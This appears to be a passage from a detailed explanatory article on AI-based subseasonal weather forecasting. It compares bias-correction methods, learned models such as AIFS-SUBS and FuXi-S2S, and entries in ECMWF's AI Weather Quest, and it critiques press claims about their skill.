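In maps of the remaining bias, PBC left smaller systematic errors than operational debiasing for temperature and precipitation in all five quintiles. For pressure, Guan and colleagues write only that PBC substantially reduced the raw ensemble's bias. Pressure also had the smallest percentage gain in skill.

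### Gains on top of PoET

PoET's output is harder to improve because the network has already removed many of the errors in ECMWF's forecasts. The team trained it on hindcasts for 2004–2022, used 2023 to choose among versions, and tested it on forecasts for 2024. The test covered 104 target dates for week three and 107 for week four.

PBC raised PoET's skill by 70–96% for precipitation, 15–24% for pressure and 5–7% for temperature. The last, small gain suggests that PoET had already removed most of the temperature error that PBC can correct. The percentage gain was largest for precipitation partly because PoET's skill there started low.

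A single year is weak evidence for a gain of 5–7%. The weather in 2024 may have suited one method more than another, and the team also used that year to choose the combination of forecasts in MicroDuet.

### Extreme weeks

For many users the average week matters less than the rare damaging one. Guan and colleagues define an extreme as a week in the top or bottom 5% of the historical range for that place and date, and they score the forecast probability of that one event. If $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the Brier skill score is

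$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (p - o)^2}{\sum (0.05 - o)^2}$$

The sums and the scale work as they do for RPSS.

Even good forecasts of rare events get very low skill scores. For example, a forecaster might correctly identify the one week in ten when the risk of extreme cold is 15%, three times the normal level, and correctly put the risk at about 3.9% in all other weeks. These forecasts would be valuable to a gas supplier, but their skill score would be only 0.023.

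The raw ensemble also gives only coarse estimates of small risks. Each of its 51 members represents about two percentage points of probability, so a 5% risk falls between two members and three. At that level, one stray member can change the stated risk by nearly half.

For week-four forecasts over 2016–2024, PBC improved predictions of extremes more than operational debiasing did. Skill rose in 96% of grid cells for precipitation, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature. The shares for precipitation and temperature are lower than for ordinary weeks, which is unsurprising because PBC has far fewer extreme weeks to learn from in each cell.

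The first version of the preprint, from April 2026, defined extremes much more loosely. It counted the whole top or bottom fifth, so an average year would have about ten extremely warm weeks and ten extremely cold ones. Its reported gains of 44–54% for temperature extremes, 35–95% for pressure and over 100% for precipitation refer to those milder events and don't apply to the 5% definition in the revised preprint.

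### Floods

To see whether better rain forecasts would help with real disasters, the team took flood records from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, an international catalogue that grades events as green, orange or red. They drew a box 20 degrees on a side around the centre of each flood and scored the forecast probability of very heavy rain in that box for the seven days from the flood's start.

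The April preprint covered 543 floods from 2022 to 2024 and defined heavy rain as the top 20% of rainfall. In these cases, the raw and debiased forecasts were routinely worse than climatology, while PBC was better than climatology in each of the three years. The revised test covers January 2016 to May 2026, defines heavy rain as the top 5%, and includes 2,435 floods for week three and 2,428 for week four. Only 88 of them, fewer than 4%, had an orange or red alert, so nearly all the evidence comes from minor floods.

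The test also measures rain, not flooding. A box of 20 degrees extends about 2,200 km from north to south, much further than most floods. Rivers may overflow because of melting snow or rain from the week before, and the seven-day window would miss both.

Scoring only the weeks when a flood happened rewards forecasts that exaggerate the risk. Suppose that in an average flood box, 10% of the cells get rain in the top 5%. A forecaster with no information who gives a 10% chance of such rain everywhere, every week, would score +0.027, slightly more than the skilled forecaster in the earlier example. Over all weeks, the same forecasts would score about −0.05.

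PBC improved forecasts over all weeks, so its better results on floods are unlikely to come merely from predicting more heavy rain. But the flood test is weaker evidence than the nine-year test, and it doesn't measure how many floods the method would have caught. The floods also cluster in the same regions and weeks, but the team's significance tests for them treat each flood as independent, unlike the tests on the main results.

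### The cold outbreak of December 2025

The team's best-known example is MicroDuet's real-time temperature forecast of 20 November 2025, which pointed to cold in the eastern United States in week four, 15 to 21 December. A severe cold outbreak arrived there in mid-December. Guan and colleagues report that ECMWF's debiased dynamical model had given no such signal.

MicroEnsemble submitted the forecast to the AI Weather Quest almost four weeks ahead, so nobody could have adjusted it afterwards. But the team chose the example afterwards, and a forecaster who issues global odds every week will always have some striking successes to show. We also can't judge from one case whether the odds were right. If a model gives a 35% chance of severe cold, the cold should fail to arrive about two times in three, and a test of the odds must give those weeks equal weight.

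*Bridging the "Predictability Desert"* (Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues, 2026) describes other successful forecasts of extreme winter weather in the eastern United States and Europe, which the team shared on social media before the events. A fair assessment of MicroDuet would need to include every forecast of severe cold it issued and every outbreak it missed. The December forecast also does not test PBC alone, because half the weight in MicroDuet's temperature forecast goes to the version that PoET had already corrected.

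### What changed between versions of the paper

Apart from extremes and floods, the revision barely changed the main results. In the April preprint, the gains over the debiased forecast were 26–38% for temperature and 16–33% for pressure. In the revision, they were 26–37% and 16–32%. The differences probably arose because the team averaged the skill scores for each date in April, but later summed the errors over all dates before calculating the score.

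The revised preprint also discloses that the team chose MicroDuet's weights by comparing three options on 2024 data. In April they had written that the weights were designed to use the strengths of both forecasts. *Nature* published the final paper in October 2026. The main-test figures above come from the revised preprint and may differ slightly from those in the final paper.

### Which result "doubled"?

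The doubling that Winn reported for a gold-standard model was actually for AIFS-SUBS. Guan and colleagues call ECMWF's dynamical ensemble the "gold standard", and with their correction its temperature skill was at most 37% higher than with the standard correction.

Several other claims of this kind have been made, each against its own baseline. The largest numbers for PBC are in an abstract, also titled *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

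| Source | What was improved | Compared with | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | AIFS-SUBS, with PBC | AIFS-SUBS before PBC, in 2025 | Skill doubled |
| Guan and colleagues | ECMWF's dynamical model, with PBC | The debiased model, 2016–2024 | 26–37% for temperature, 16–32% for pressure |
| MicroEnsemble | ECMWF's dynamical model, with all of MicroDuet | The debiased model | Skill doubled |
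| *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"* | ECMWF's dynamical model, with PBC | Not named | 70–80% for precipitation, over 200% for temperature and pressure |
| Microsoft | CFSv2 and ECMWF's dynamical model, with the older ABC | The operational models | Skill doubled or tripled |

MicroEnsemble's claim uses the right baseline for a forecast centre, which would already be debiasing its output. But the claim is about MicroDuet, which includes PoET, so the improvement can't all be attributed to PBC.

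The figures in the ICLR abstract are hard to reconcile with the nine-year test. The abstract's gain of over 200% for temperature is far higher than the test's gain over the debiased model. A percentage gain over the raw model has no clear meaning for temperature or pressure, because the raw skill was negative for both. A rise in skill from −0.05 to +0.10, for example, is a large improvement but can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage. The precipitation figure doesn't fit either, since PBC tripled the raw model's skill and the debiased model had almost none. The abstract presumably uses results from a different period or an earlier version of the method.

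Microsoft's claim of doubled skill was about ABC, PBC's predecessor, at weeks 3–4 and 5–6. The published ABC paper reported a smaller improvement of 40–90% for ECMWF's model, measured with the correlation score, which does not account for overconfidence. The claims of doubled skill in 2023 and 2026 do not together mean that skill has quadrupled.

### Did forecasts beat climatology for the first time?

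ECMWF's debiased model already had positive skill for temperature and pressure in weeks three and four, so Winn's claim that forecasts at this range now beat climatology for the first time is wrong for both. For precipitation, even the raw ensemble had a little skill. A centre that used debiased forecasts for temperature and pressure and raw ones for precipitation would have beaten climatology on all three, on average, without any machine learning.

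The claim may come from the raw forecasts, which are worse than climatology for two of the three variables. PBC achieves less than claimed, but it does turn the same model runs into forecasts with positive average skill for all three variables, by a larger margin than operational debiasing provides.

### Does it work out to six weeks?

Many headlines mention six weeks, including *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) in *Popular Science* and CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks*. So does a Gizmodo article on extreme weather that MIT lists as *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*. But Guan and colleagues scored forecasts only through day 32, about four and a half weeks. ECMWF's model runs to day 46, so someone could train PBC on weeks five and six, but we can't infer from the published gains how well it would work there.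 There might be more error to correct, but the useful signal would almost certainly be weaker.

*The Boston Globe* described the forecast range more accurately. According to MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*, the newspaper's meteorologist Ken Mahan wrote of better forecasts from two weeks to "over a month away". He also called the technique "a tremendous breakthrough" in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% reduction in temperature error.

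The word "reliable" in Paul's headline has two meanings. To forecasters, odds are reliable if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. PBC improves forecasts in this sense by reducing the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Most readers, though, would take a reliable forecast to be one that usually comes true. If a forecast gives the most likely fifth of outcomes a chance of about one in three, the actual outcome will fall outside that fifth about two times in three, even if the odds are perfect.

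Paul's article also includes the claim that the method "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". Judah Cohen, the MIT climatologist on the team, told Winn that he had never fully believed in a two-week limit because the atmosphere tends to repeat the same patterns. But PBC estimates probabilities for weekly averages, which forecasters were already predicting with some skill. It doesn't predict which day a storm will arrive, and its results provide no evidence about how fast small errors grow.

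Guan and colleagues describe AIFS-SUBS as better than debiased ECMWF for precipitation and about as good for temperature and pressure, so Winn was also too harsh on AI models when he wrote that they are even worse than dynamical models at longer ranges.

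## How do fully learned forecasters work at these ranges, and how good are they?

Fully learned forecasters now beat dynamical models on most measures up to about two weeks ahead. ECMWF began running its learned model AIFS operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that these models' medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of ECMWF's dynamical forecasts. Precipitation forecasts improve by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra range. The learned models also predict tropical cyclone positions better, but they make the storms too weak, so their intensity errors are generally larger.

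In weeks three to six, the best learned models are only about level with ECMWF's dynamical model, and those designed for shorter ranges can fall behind it. Dynamical models improve slowly at this range too. Haiden and Chevallier find only a marginally significant upward trend in the skill of ECMWF's model in weeks three and four.

### Why longer ranges are harder

A learned model usually reaches week six in many short steps, each starting from the output of the one before, so errors can build up. Suppose a model adds 0.02°C of false warming at every step and nothing removes it. With six-hour steps, the forecast for day 42 comes after 168 steps and is 3.4°C too warm. With daily steps and the same error per step, it is only 0.8°C too warm. Fewer steps give errors fewer chances to accumulate, though real errors are less regular than this and predicting a full day ahead is harder than predicting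 six hours ahead.

Training such a model directly on its week-three forecasts would require tracing how each parameter affects the result through dozens of steps. According to ECMWF, this takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, because the gradients that guide the adjustments tend to vanish or explode. Developers therefore train on the next few hours or days, where day-to-day weather swamps the weak signals that matter in week three. PBC avoids the problem because it learns from weekly odds at the lead time it corrects.

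Most learned models also simulate only the atmosphere. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, De Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNetV2 with dynamical models run by the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. In week three, the dynamical models predicted temperature better over the oceans, and the researchers think simulating the ocean probably helped. The learned models take in the surface temperature but nothing from below the surface. That leaves out useful information, because a deep layer of warm water holds much more heat than a shallow one at the same surface temperature.

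ECMWF is working to close this gap. Its *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes AIFS Marine, a prototype that forecasts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean with a single learned model.

These models are hard to train and test because there are few independent past cases. GraphCast's developers used data up to 2021, which left de Burgh-Day and colleagues with two and a half years of later data, or 60 forecasts, for an independent test. They also ran 456 forecasts from 1981–2018, but those years overlap with the training data, which probably makes the learned models look better than they are.

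GraphCast predicted the MJO much worse, relative to the other models, in the clean test than in the long one. Memorisation of the training years and uncorrected bias could both have contributed to the drop. GraphCast has large wind biases near Indonesia, where the MJO passes, and the clean test contained too few forecasts to estimate and remove each model's bias. It also contained few MJO events, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from memorisation.

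### How AIFS-SUBS makes a forecast

ECMWF built AIFS-SUBS from AIFS-CRPS, a medium-range ensemble model. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) had already tested that model at longer ranges in *AIFS-CRPS*, and its uncorrected forecasts were more skilful than those of ECMWF's dynamical model. With both models' biases removed, the learned model kept a considerable lead for two to three weeks, after which the two were very similar. Much of its original advantage therefore came from having smaller biases, and forecast centres can already remove a dynamical model's biases.

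The new model has about 230 million parameters and a grid spacing of roughly 100 km. From the state of the atmosphere now and 24 hours ago, it predicts the change over the next 24 hours:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i(t+24\,\text{h}) = \mathbf{x}(t) + f_{\theta}\big(\mathbf{x}(t),\, \mathbf{x}(t-24\,\text{h}),\, \mathbf{z}_i\big)$$

Here $i$ is the ensemble member, $f_\theta$ is the neural network and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a set of random numbers. AIFS-CRPS uses six-hour steps, so using 24-hour steps instead cuts the number needed to reach day 42 by three-quarters. But the model then works with snapshots from a single time of day, so it can't represent the daily cycle of heating and cooling. ECMWF hopes to return to six-hour steps once it can control the build-up of errors, or else to predict daily averages.

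#### Creating an ensemble from noise

Without the random numbers, the same starting state would always give the same forecast. At each step, the program draws four random numbers for every point on the network's internal grid, or nearly 44,000 for each member. A small network converts them into adjustments that scale and shift the values inside each of the main network's 16 processing layers. Training determines how these adjustments change the forecast. Useful adjustments might strengthen a developing storm in one member and weaken it in another, instead of adding meaningless speckle.

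Whether training produces realistic differences depends on the score it minimises. Many early learned models minimised the squared error of a single forecast, and the best way to do that is to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a region will be either 3°C above normal or 3°C below, with equal chances. A forecast of exactly normal has a squared error of 9 every time, although normal weather never occurs. A forecast drawn at random from the two possibilities has an average squared error of 18. Squared-error training therefore favours smooth maps that lose detail further into the forecast.

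The CRPS, which PoET also uses, has the opposite effect here. It takes the members' average distance from the outcome and subtracts half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better, and the model does best when its members behave like samples from the real odds. If every member predicts normal weather, the score is 3. If the members are independent draws from the two real possibilities, both average distances are 3, so the score is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$.

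Training uses only four members at a time, which requires a small change to the formula. The ordinary CRPS averages the distance over all 16 pairs, including the four that pair a member with itself and always have a distance of zero. That understates the spread by a quarter. The "fair" CRPS uses only the 12 pairs of different members:

$$\text{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

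But with the fair version, if three of the four members match the outcome $y$ exactly, the fourth can take any value without changing the score. To prevent this in AIFS-CRPS, Lang and colleagues mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one. AIFS-SUBS also trains on an "almost fair" score of this kind.

#### Adding the stratosphere

AIFS-CRPS covered the atmosphere up to 50 hPa (about 20 km), and its stratospheric forecasts were significantly worse than the dynamical model's. AIFS-SUBS extends to 2 hPa (above 40 km) so that it can represent sudden stratospheric warmings. ECMWF compared versions with and without the extra levels and found that the added levels improved forecasts of the lower and middle atmosphere by 1–2% in the northern winter but made little difference in other seasons and regions.

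Including ERA5's estimates of stratospheric humidity made the forecasts worse, so the team left them out. It also replaced ERA5's upper-level data for 2000–2006 with a corrected version, because the original has a known temperature bias.

AIFS-SUBS also predicts how much heat the Earth radiates to space. Tall thunderclouds have cold tops that radiate less heat, so low values show where the MJO's storms are. AIFS-CRPS did not predict this, so researchers had to judge its MJO forecasts from the winds alone.

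#### Holding back five years

The first stage of training teaches the model to predict one day ahead, using ERA5 data for 1979–2006 and 2012–2024. The second trains it on three consecutive days. Longer sequences didn't improve the scores.

ECMWF made two versions. AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 uses only ERA5, and ECMWF entered it in the AI Weather Quest. AIFS-SUBS also trains on recent operational analyses in the second stage, because real-time forecasts will start from them.

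The team held back 2007–2011 for testing. Those five years include an El Niño, a strong La Niña and several major stratospheric warmings. One year would be enough to test a medium-range model, but it might not include a stratospheric warming. Still, subseasonal researchers usually test on about 20 years. The network also trained on years both before and after the test period, so it may have learned about the climate trend from later years, which a real forecast could not use.

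### AIFS-SUBS against ECMWF's dynamical model

For the main test, ECMWF ran both models from 300 start dates in the held-back years, with ten members each. The researchers scored weekly averages with the fair CRPS after subtracting each model's own climate, much as operational debiasing does. Below the stratosphere, the results were as follows:

| Lead time | Northern Hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
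| Weeks 1–2 | About equal; AIFS-SUBS slightly better near the surface in week 1 | AIFS-SUBS better |
| Weeks 3–4 | About equal | About equal |
| Weeks 5–6 | About equal | About equal for most variables; AIFS-SUBS worse for temperature |

The weaker tropical temperature forecasts in weeks five and six are consistent with the model's lack of an ocean. ECMWF expects a link to ocean and land models to help most in the tropics and with surface weather over land.

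Before correction, AIFS-SUBS had smaller biases than the dynamical model for most variables in all six weeks. The difference was largest in the tropics, at more than 5%, although AIFS-SUBS was worse there for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. Smaller biases help anyone who uses raw output, but forecast centres remove most of the bias, so the two models' near-equal skill after correction matters more to them.

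#### The Madden–Julian Oscillation

The standard MJO index combines winds at two heights with the heat that the Earth radiates to space. Researchers often call an MJO forecast skilful while its correlation with the observed index stays above 0.5. For the part of the index based on outgoing heat, AIFS-SUBS was skilful for 33 days and the dynamical model for 25. The MJO became too weak in both models as the forecast went on, but less so in AIFS-SUBS.

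For the full index, AIFS-SUBS matched or beat the dynamical model, but its lead in the probabilistic score was not significant after day 12. The eight-day gain therefore applies to predictions of where the storms are, not to the MJO as a whole or to weather in Europe or North America. ECMWF also warns that five years contain few independent MJO events, so the gain could differ in another period.

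#### Sudden stratospheric warmings

The most striking case is the warming of January 2009. In forecasts started on 13 January, half the AIFS-SUBS members correctly predicted that the winds around the pole would reverse, while none of the dynamical model's members did.

The test period had only four such warmings, too few to compare skill reliably. ECMWF therefore counted every warming in any ensemble member, whether or not it really happened. AIFS-SUBS produced 112 and the dynamical model 98, and about half in each model had a strong effect on surface weather. After these simulated warmings, AIFS-SUBS produced the typical pattern of cold, dry weather in northern Europe and warm, wet weather in the south. The learned model can therefore produce realistic warmings at a realistic rate, but the counts are not evidence that it predicts their timing better. Overall, the two models forecast the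 northern stratosphere about equally well.

#### A test on future weather

ECMWF also compared AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 with the dynamical model over 29 weeks of real-time forecasts, from August 2025 to February 2026. AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 had a slightly higher RPSS on average in weeks three and four, but the difference was too small to show which model was better. The dynamical model was better for temperature in both weeks, the two scored about the same for pressure, and the learned model was significantly better for precipitation in week three.

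Ensemble size could account for a narrow lead of this kind. AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 had 200 members, and ECMWF describes the dynamical ensemble as having 51. If an ensemble's $M$ members are independent draws from the correct odds, chance variation among them raises the expected error to

$$\text{RPS}_M = \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)\text{RPS}_\infty$$

where $\text{RPS}_\infty$ is the error of an unlimited ensemble. The increase is about 2% with 51 members and 0.5% with 200. The difference is worth about 0.014 in RPSS, nearly half the average skill of 0.03 that AIFS-SUBS had in 2025. Users still benefit from the larger ensemble, which is practical because a learned model is so cheap to run. But a lead that comes from ensemble size does not mean that the learned model represents the atmosphere better.

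### Were AI models worse at long range?

Winn's statement that AI models are worse than dynamical ones at longer ranges was true of some earlier models but is too harsh on AIFS-SUBS. In 2021, Jonathan Weyn, who later worked on PBC, and colleagues built a learned ensemble that kept some skill beyond two weeks but was less skillful than dynamical models.

The statement also partly fits medium-range models that researchers run for longer than their developers intended. In weeks three and four, de Burgh-Day and colleagues found that GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 were about as skilful as one run of the dynamical model, but worse than the average of its nine-member ensemble. Each learned model produced only a single forecast, so the second comparison is uneven. Averaging cancels much of the unpredictable variation between runs. In an ideal ensemble, if one member has a correlation $r$ with the real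 weather, the average of $M$ members has a correlation of

$$r_M = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/M}}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and nine members, the formula gives 0.37. A learned ensemble might therefore close much of the gap. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because GraphCast's squared-error training has already smoothed away some of the variation that averaging removes.

#### FuXi-S2S

FuXi-S2S, a learned model from China, forecasts daily averages for 42 days and creates its ensemble by perturbing the network's internal description of the weather. By 2024, its developers had reported that it beat ECMWF's dynamical model for precipitation and extended skilful MJO forecasts from 30 days to 36.

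FuXi-S2S's overall lead has not held up against newer models. In 29 weeks of real-time forecasts, ECMWF found that AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 scored significantly higher on average than FuXi-S2S and matched the dynamical model. FuXi-S2S still had the highest estimated precipitation skill in both weeks, so that part of the original claim looks more durable.

#### SFNO-HENS and NeuralGCM

A fairer test of medium-range models gives them ensembles too. Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, ran two of them from 447 start dates between October and March in 2004–2023. SFNO-HENS, from Nvidia, is fully learned. Its 58 members came from 29 separately trained copies of the network, each run from two sets of starting conditions. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, solves the physical equations for large-scale air motion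 and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as those inside clouds. It had ten members, and ECMWF's dynamical model had 11.

The three models predicted the large-scale winter weather pattern over the eastern North Pacific and western North America about equally well. The average correlation was about 0.5 in week three and 0.2 in week five, which Peings and colleagues consider too low for any of the models to forecast western U.S. weather reliably. They tested the models on pressure patterns and winds, so the results don't show whether the models were also equally good at giving odds for surface temperature or rain.

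Many of the start dates overlap with the training data, which ended in 2015 for SFNO-HENS and 2019 for NeuralGCM. Peings and colleagues assumed that this would make little difference after week two. When they used only 2020–2023, which neither model was trained on, the learned models' average correlation fell by about 0.1, but ECMWF's model fell by a similar amount. Those years were probably harder to predict, so the learned models' scores for the full period do not seem to depend mainly on memorised weather.

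SFNO-HENS also became unstable in 329 of its 25,926 runs (1.3%), and some temperatures fell below absolute zero. The researchers discarded these runs. An operational centre would need to discard such runs automatically.

The MJO results from these studies look as if they could be ranked, but each used different years and a different index:

| Test | What the index measures | ECMWF's dynamical model | Learned or part-physics models |
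|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi-S2S developers, 2017–2021 | Winds and outgoing heat, all year | 30 days | FuXi-S2S: 36 days |
| Peings and colleagues, 2004–2023 | Winds, October to March | 31 days | SFNO-HENS: 33 days; NeuralGCM: 31 days |
| Peings and colleagues, 2020–2023 only | Winds, October to March | 33 days | SFNO-HENS: 34 days; NeuralGCM: 32 days |
| ECMWF, 2007–2011 | Outgoing heat only, all year | 25 days | AIFS-SUBS: 33 days |

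The result for ECMWF's own model ranges from 25 to 33 days depending on the test, a difference as large as most of the reported gains, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The fully learned models were ahead in every row, but SFNO-HENS led by only one or two days, and Peings and colleagues caution against overinterpreting that lead.

### Forecasting directly from observations

All these models still depend on a physics-based estimate of the atmosphere for their training data and starting conditions. ECMWF's AI-DOP (AI direct observation prediction) project tries to remove that dependence with a model that forecasts directly from observations, and is therefore end-to-end in the strict sense.

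*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) describes the project's GraphDOP model, which takes in 12 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments. One part of the network converts these scattered readings into an internal description of the atmosphere on a regular grid, and another moves that description forward in time. A third part uses the result to predict what each instrument would measure. Training compares these predictions with the real measurements, so it never needs a complete map of the true weather.

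The first paper, *GraphDOP* (2024), reported forecasts up to five days ahead. Boucher and colleagues later tested an improved version out to ten days for June 2022 and compared it with ECMWF's dynamical model at the same resolution. In the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate higher in the atmosphere for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the dynamical model was better. GraphDOP was better for temperature near the ground until day four and for surface wind through day ten.

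Part of GraphDOP's surface advantage may arise because the researchers scored both models against station readings. GraphDOP trains on such readings, so it can learn local features that a dynamical model's grid averages out. One summer month is also a small sample, and GraphDOP had larger errors in winter. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a significant gap between models of this kind and operational dynamical systems.

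By November 2026, ECMWF was running a prototype every day. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and can issue a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. That speed is most useful for forecasts of the next few hours or days. The published scores for AI-DOP extend only to day ten, so they don't show how skilful it is in weeks three to six.

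## Which approach has done best in real-time competition?

Most of the comparisons so far use past weather, so researchers could have tuned their models after seeing some of the results. The training years of learned models also often overlap with the test years. A real-time test avoids both problems because researchers make their forecasts before the weather happens.

ECMWF has run a real-time competition, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. MicroDuet led the first two seasons, autumn and winter. ECMWF named three other teams as the top scorers in spring 2026, and in October a Chinese company announced that its model had taken first place.

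### How the Quest works

Each week, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure for weeks three and four, giving a probability for each quintile. For example, a forecast issued on 14 May 2026 covers 1–7 June and 8–14 June. ECMWF scores the forecasts against ERA5T, the preliminary, near-real-time version of ERA5, using the ranked probability skill score (RPSS).

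The year has four 13-week seasons, and each team can enter up to three models. To get an overall season score, a team has to forecast all three variables throughout. Only 13 of 35 teams did this in the first season and 18 of 37 in the second. Teams that missed a forecast for technical reasons could still send it in by email, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026).

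The overall score is the average over the three variables, so a large lead in one can make up for a weak result in another.

ECMWF sorts the entries by how they use dynamical forecasts. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, counted the models in each class that earned a full score in at least one of the first two seasons:

| Class | How it makes a forecast | Models | Example |
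|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Learns from observations or reanalysis and uses no current dynamical forecast | 19 | AIFShera, from ECMWF |
| Post-processing | Corrects or combines dynamical forecasts, which supply most of the signal | 8 | MicroDuet |
| Hybrid | Merges dynamical forecasts and past observations in one learned model | 7 | FengshunHybrid |
| Unknown | The team gave no description | 4 | – |

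The boundaries between the classes are loose because ECMWF inferred the classes from the teams' own descriptions. MicroEnsemble, for instance, ticked both "post-processing" and "hybrid" on the questionnaires on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page.

That team used all three of its places, entering PoET alone as Huracan, PBC alone as StillLearning, and the two combined as MicroDuet. MicroDuet scored best of the three in each of the first two seasons.

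### Autumn 2025

In September–November 2025, MicroEnsemble placed first for all three variables at both lead times. Guan and colleagues report that MicroDuet's precipitation skill was 0.06–0.07, while the debiased dynamical models from all six forecast centres in the comparison scored below zero, meaning they did worse than the historical odds. On the scale used earlier, a skill of 0.065 is a small gain, lowering the average error from 0.80 to about 0.75.

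The runner-up at both lead times was CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University. Its slides in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* describe three models:

- Fengshun learns from ERA5 and predicts the weekly quintiles directly. It is easy to update, but the team found its scores limited.
- FengshunAdjust averages three learned models, which differ in how the team trained them. It uses no dynamical forecasts.
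- FengshunHybrid combines FengshunAdjust with ECMWF's dynamical model.

The hybrid, which combined a good dynamical forecast with a learned one, did better than FengshunAdjust in week three but worse in week four. The team listed how to balance the two kinds of forecast as an unsolved problem. It also reported that FengshunAdjust's pressure scores dropped sharply in two of the weeks and that its rain forecasts were blurred.

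A third presentation shows that a learned model can do very badly on one variable but not on others. Fahamu, a team from a regional climate centre in Kenya, ran ECMWF's medium-range AI ensemble out to the Quest's lead times. In ten weeks of week-three forecasts, the ensemble's skill averaged about 0.05 for pressure, −0.05 for temperature and −1.24 for precipitation.

The last figure is worse than random guessing would produce. If a forecaster gives one quintile a 100% chance, the RPS is the number of steps between that quintile and the one that occurs. Picking a quintile at random gives an average RPS of 1.6, twice climatology's 0.80, for a skill of −1.0. Always choosing the wettest quintile gives an average of 2 and a skill of −1.5. Fahamu's rain forecasts scored between these two, so they probably had a large systematic error, such as predicting far too much or too little rain almost everywhere.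 ECMWF still singled the team out for its skilful temperature and pressure forecasts.

At the same webinar, ECMWF concluded that AI had outperformed dynamical models for all variables and lead times, with the largest gains in the tropics. It had compared the average of a group of AI entries with the average of the dynamical models, so we can't tell which kind of AI produced the gain. ECMWF's later tests of individual models were less favourable to the fully learned ones.

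### Winter 2025–26

MicroEnsemble led again at both lead times in December–February. MicroDuet's developers report that it was the only entry to beat the combined forecast of six dynamical models for every variable. That combined forecast is hard to beat because averaging models from several centres cancels some of their separate errors.

Only seven of the 18 teams with full scores beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026). They were MicroEnsemble, LP, ECMWF's own AIFS team, CMAandFDU, UWAtmos, CLiMA and an anonymous team called scienceAI.

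#### A short script in second place

The most surprising result came from LP, which finished second in week three and third in week four. LP is a single engineer, Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center, whose model, LPM, needs no training. ECMWF (2026) described the top of the table as close, with MicroEnsemble "just above" LP.

LPM converts ECMWF's dynamical ensemble into probabilities in two ways, then uses a weighted average of the two as its forecast. The first method is the usual debiasing. The second subtracts the average error of the last four weeks from the temperature forecasts and of the last three weeks from the pressure forecasts, leaving precipitation unchanged. It then compares the ensemble members with thresholds from ERA5 rather than from the model's own hindcasts.

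Peng's slides in ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* compare the results with ECMWF's dynamical model:

| Variable | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

LPM ranks high mostly because of its precipitation forecasts, which account for about three-quarters of its net lead over ECMWF in week three and nearly all of it in week four. Its pressure forecasts were worse than those of the model it started from, possibly because three weeks of errors are too few to give a stable estimate of the bias.

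For precipitation, the second set of odds comes from the raw ensemble, which Peng found did much better than the debiased one. The nine-year test of PBC had shown the same. Blending the two did better still. Peng told ECMWF that the precipitation method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

This makes sophisticated machine learning look less important to MicroDuet's win, at least for that winter's average score. Both leading teams started from ECMWF's dynamical ensemble and processed it better than the standard method does. MicroDuet did better because it improved the forecasts of all three variables, whereas LPM's losses on pressure offset some of its gains on the other two.

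LPM also shows that the class labels are uncertain. Talib and colleagues mention it as a hybrid, but the method Peng describes better fits their definition of post-processing.

#### The best fully learned entry

ECMWF's AIFS team came third in week three and fourth in week four, the highest rank of any team with a purely data-driven model. One of its entries, AIFShera, scored relatively well in three cold spells that ECMWF examined in January 2026, in Europe, Eurasia and North America. ECMWF chose these weeks because they were cold, so they are better evidence that a learned model can predict cold spells than that its probabilities for cold are accurate in general.

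### Which models beat ECMWF's dynamical forecast?

A model's rank in the table does not show whether its lead is larger than chance would produce. In March 2026, Talib and colleagues tested this by comparing the best entry in each class with ECMWF's dynamical model over all 26 weeks of the first two seasons.

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which depends on how consistently one forecast beats another and gives a single spectacular week only limited influence. Let $d_w$ be the difference in skill between the two forecasts in week $w$. The test ranks the 26 differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 26 for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the weeks that the new model won:

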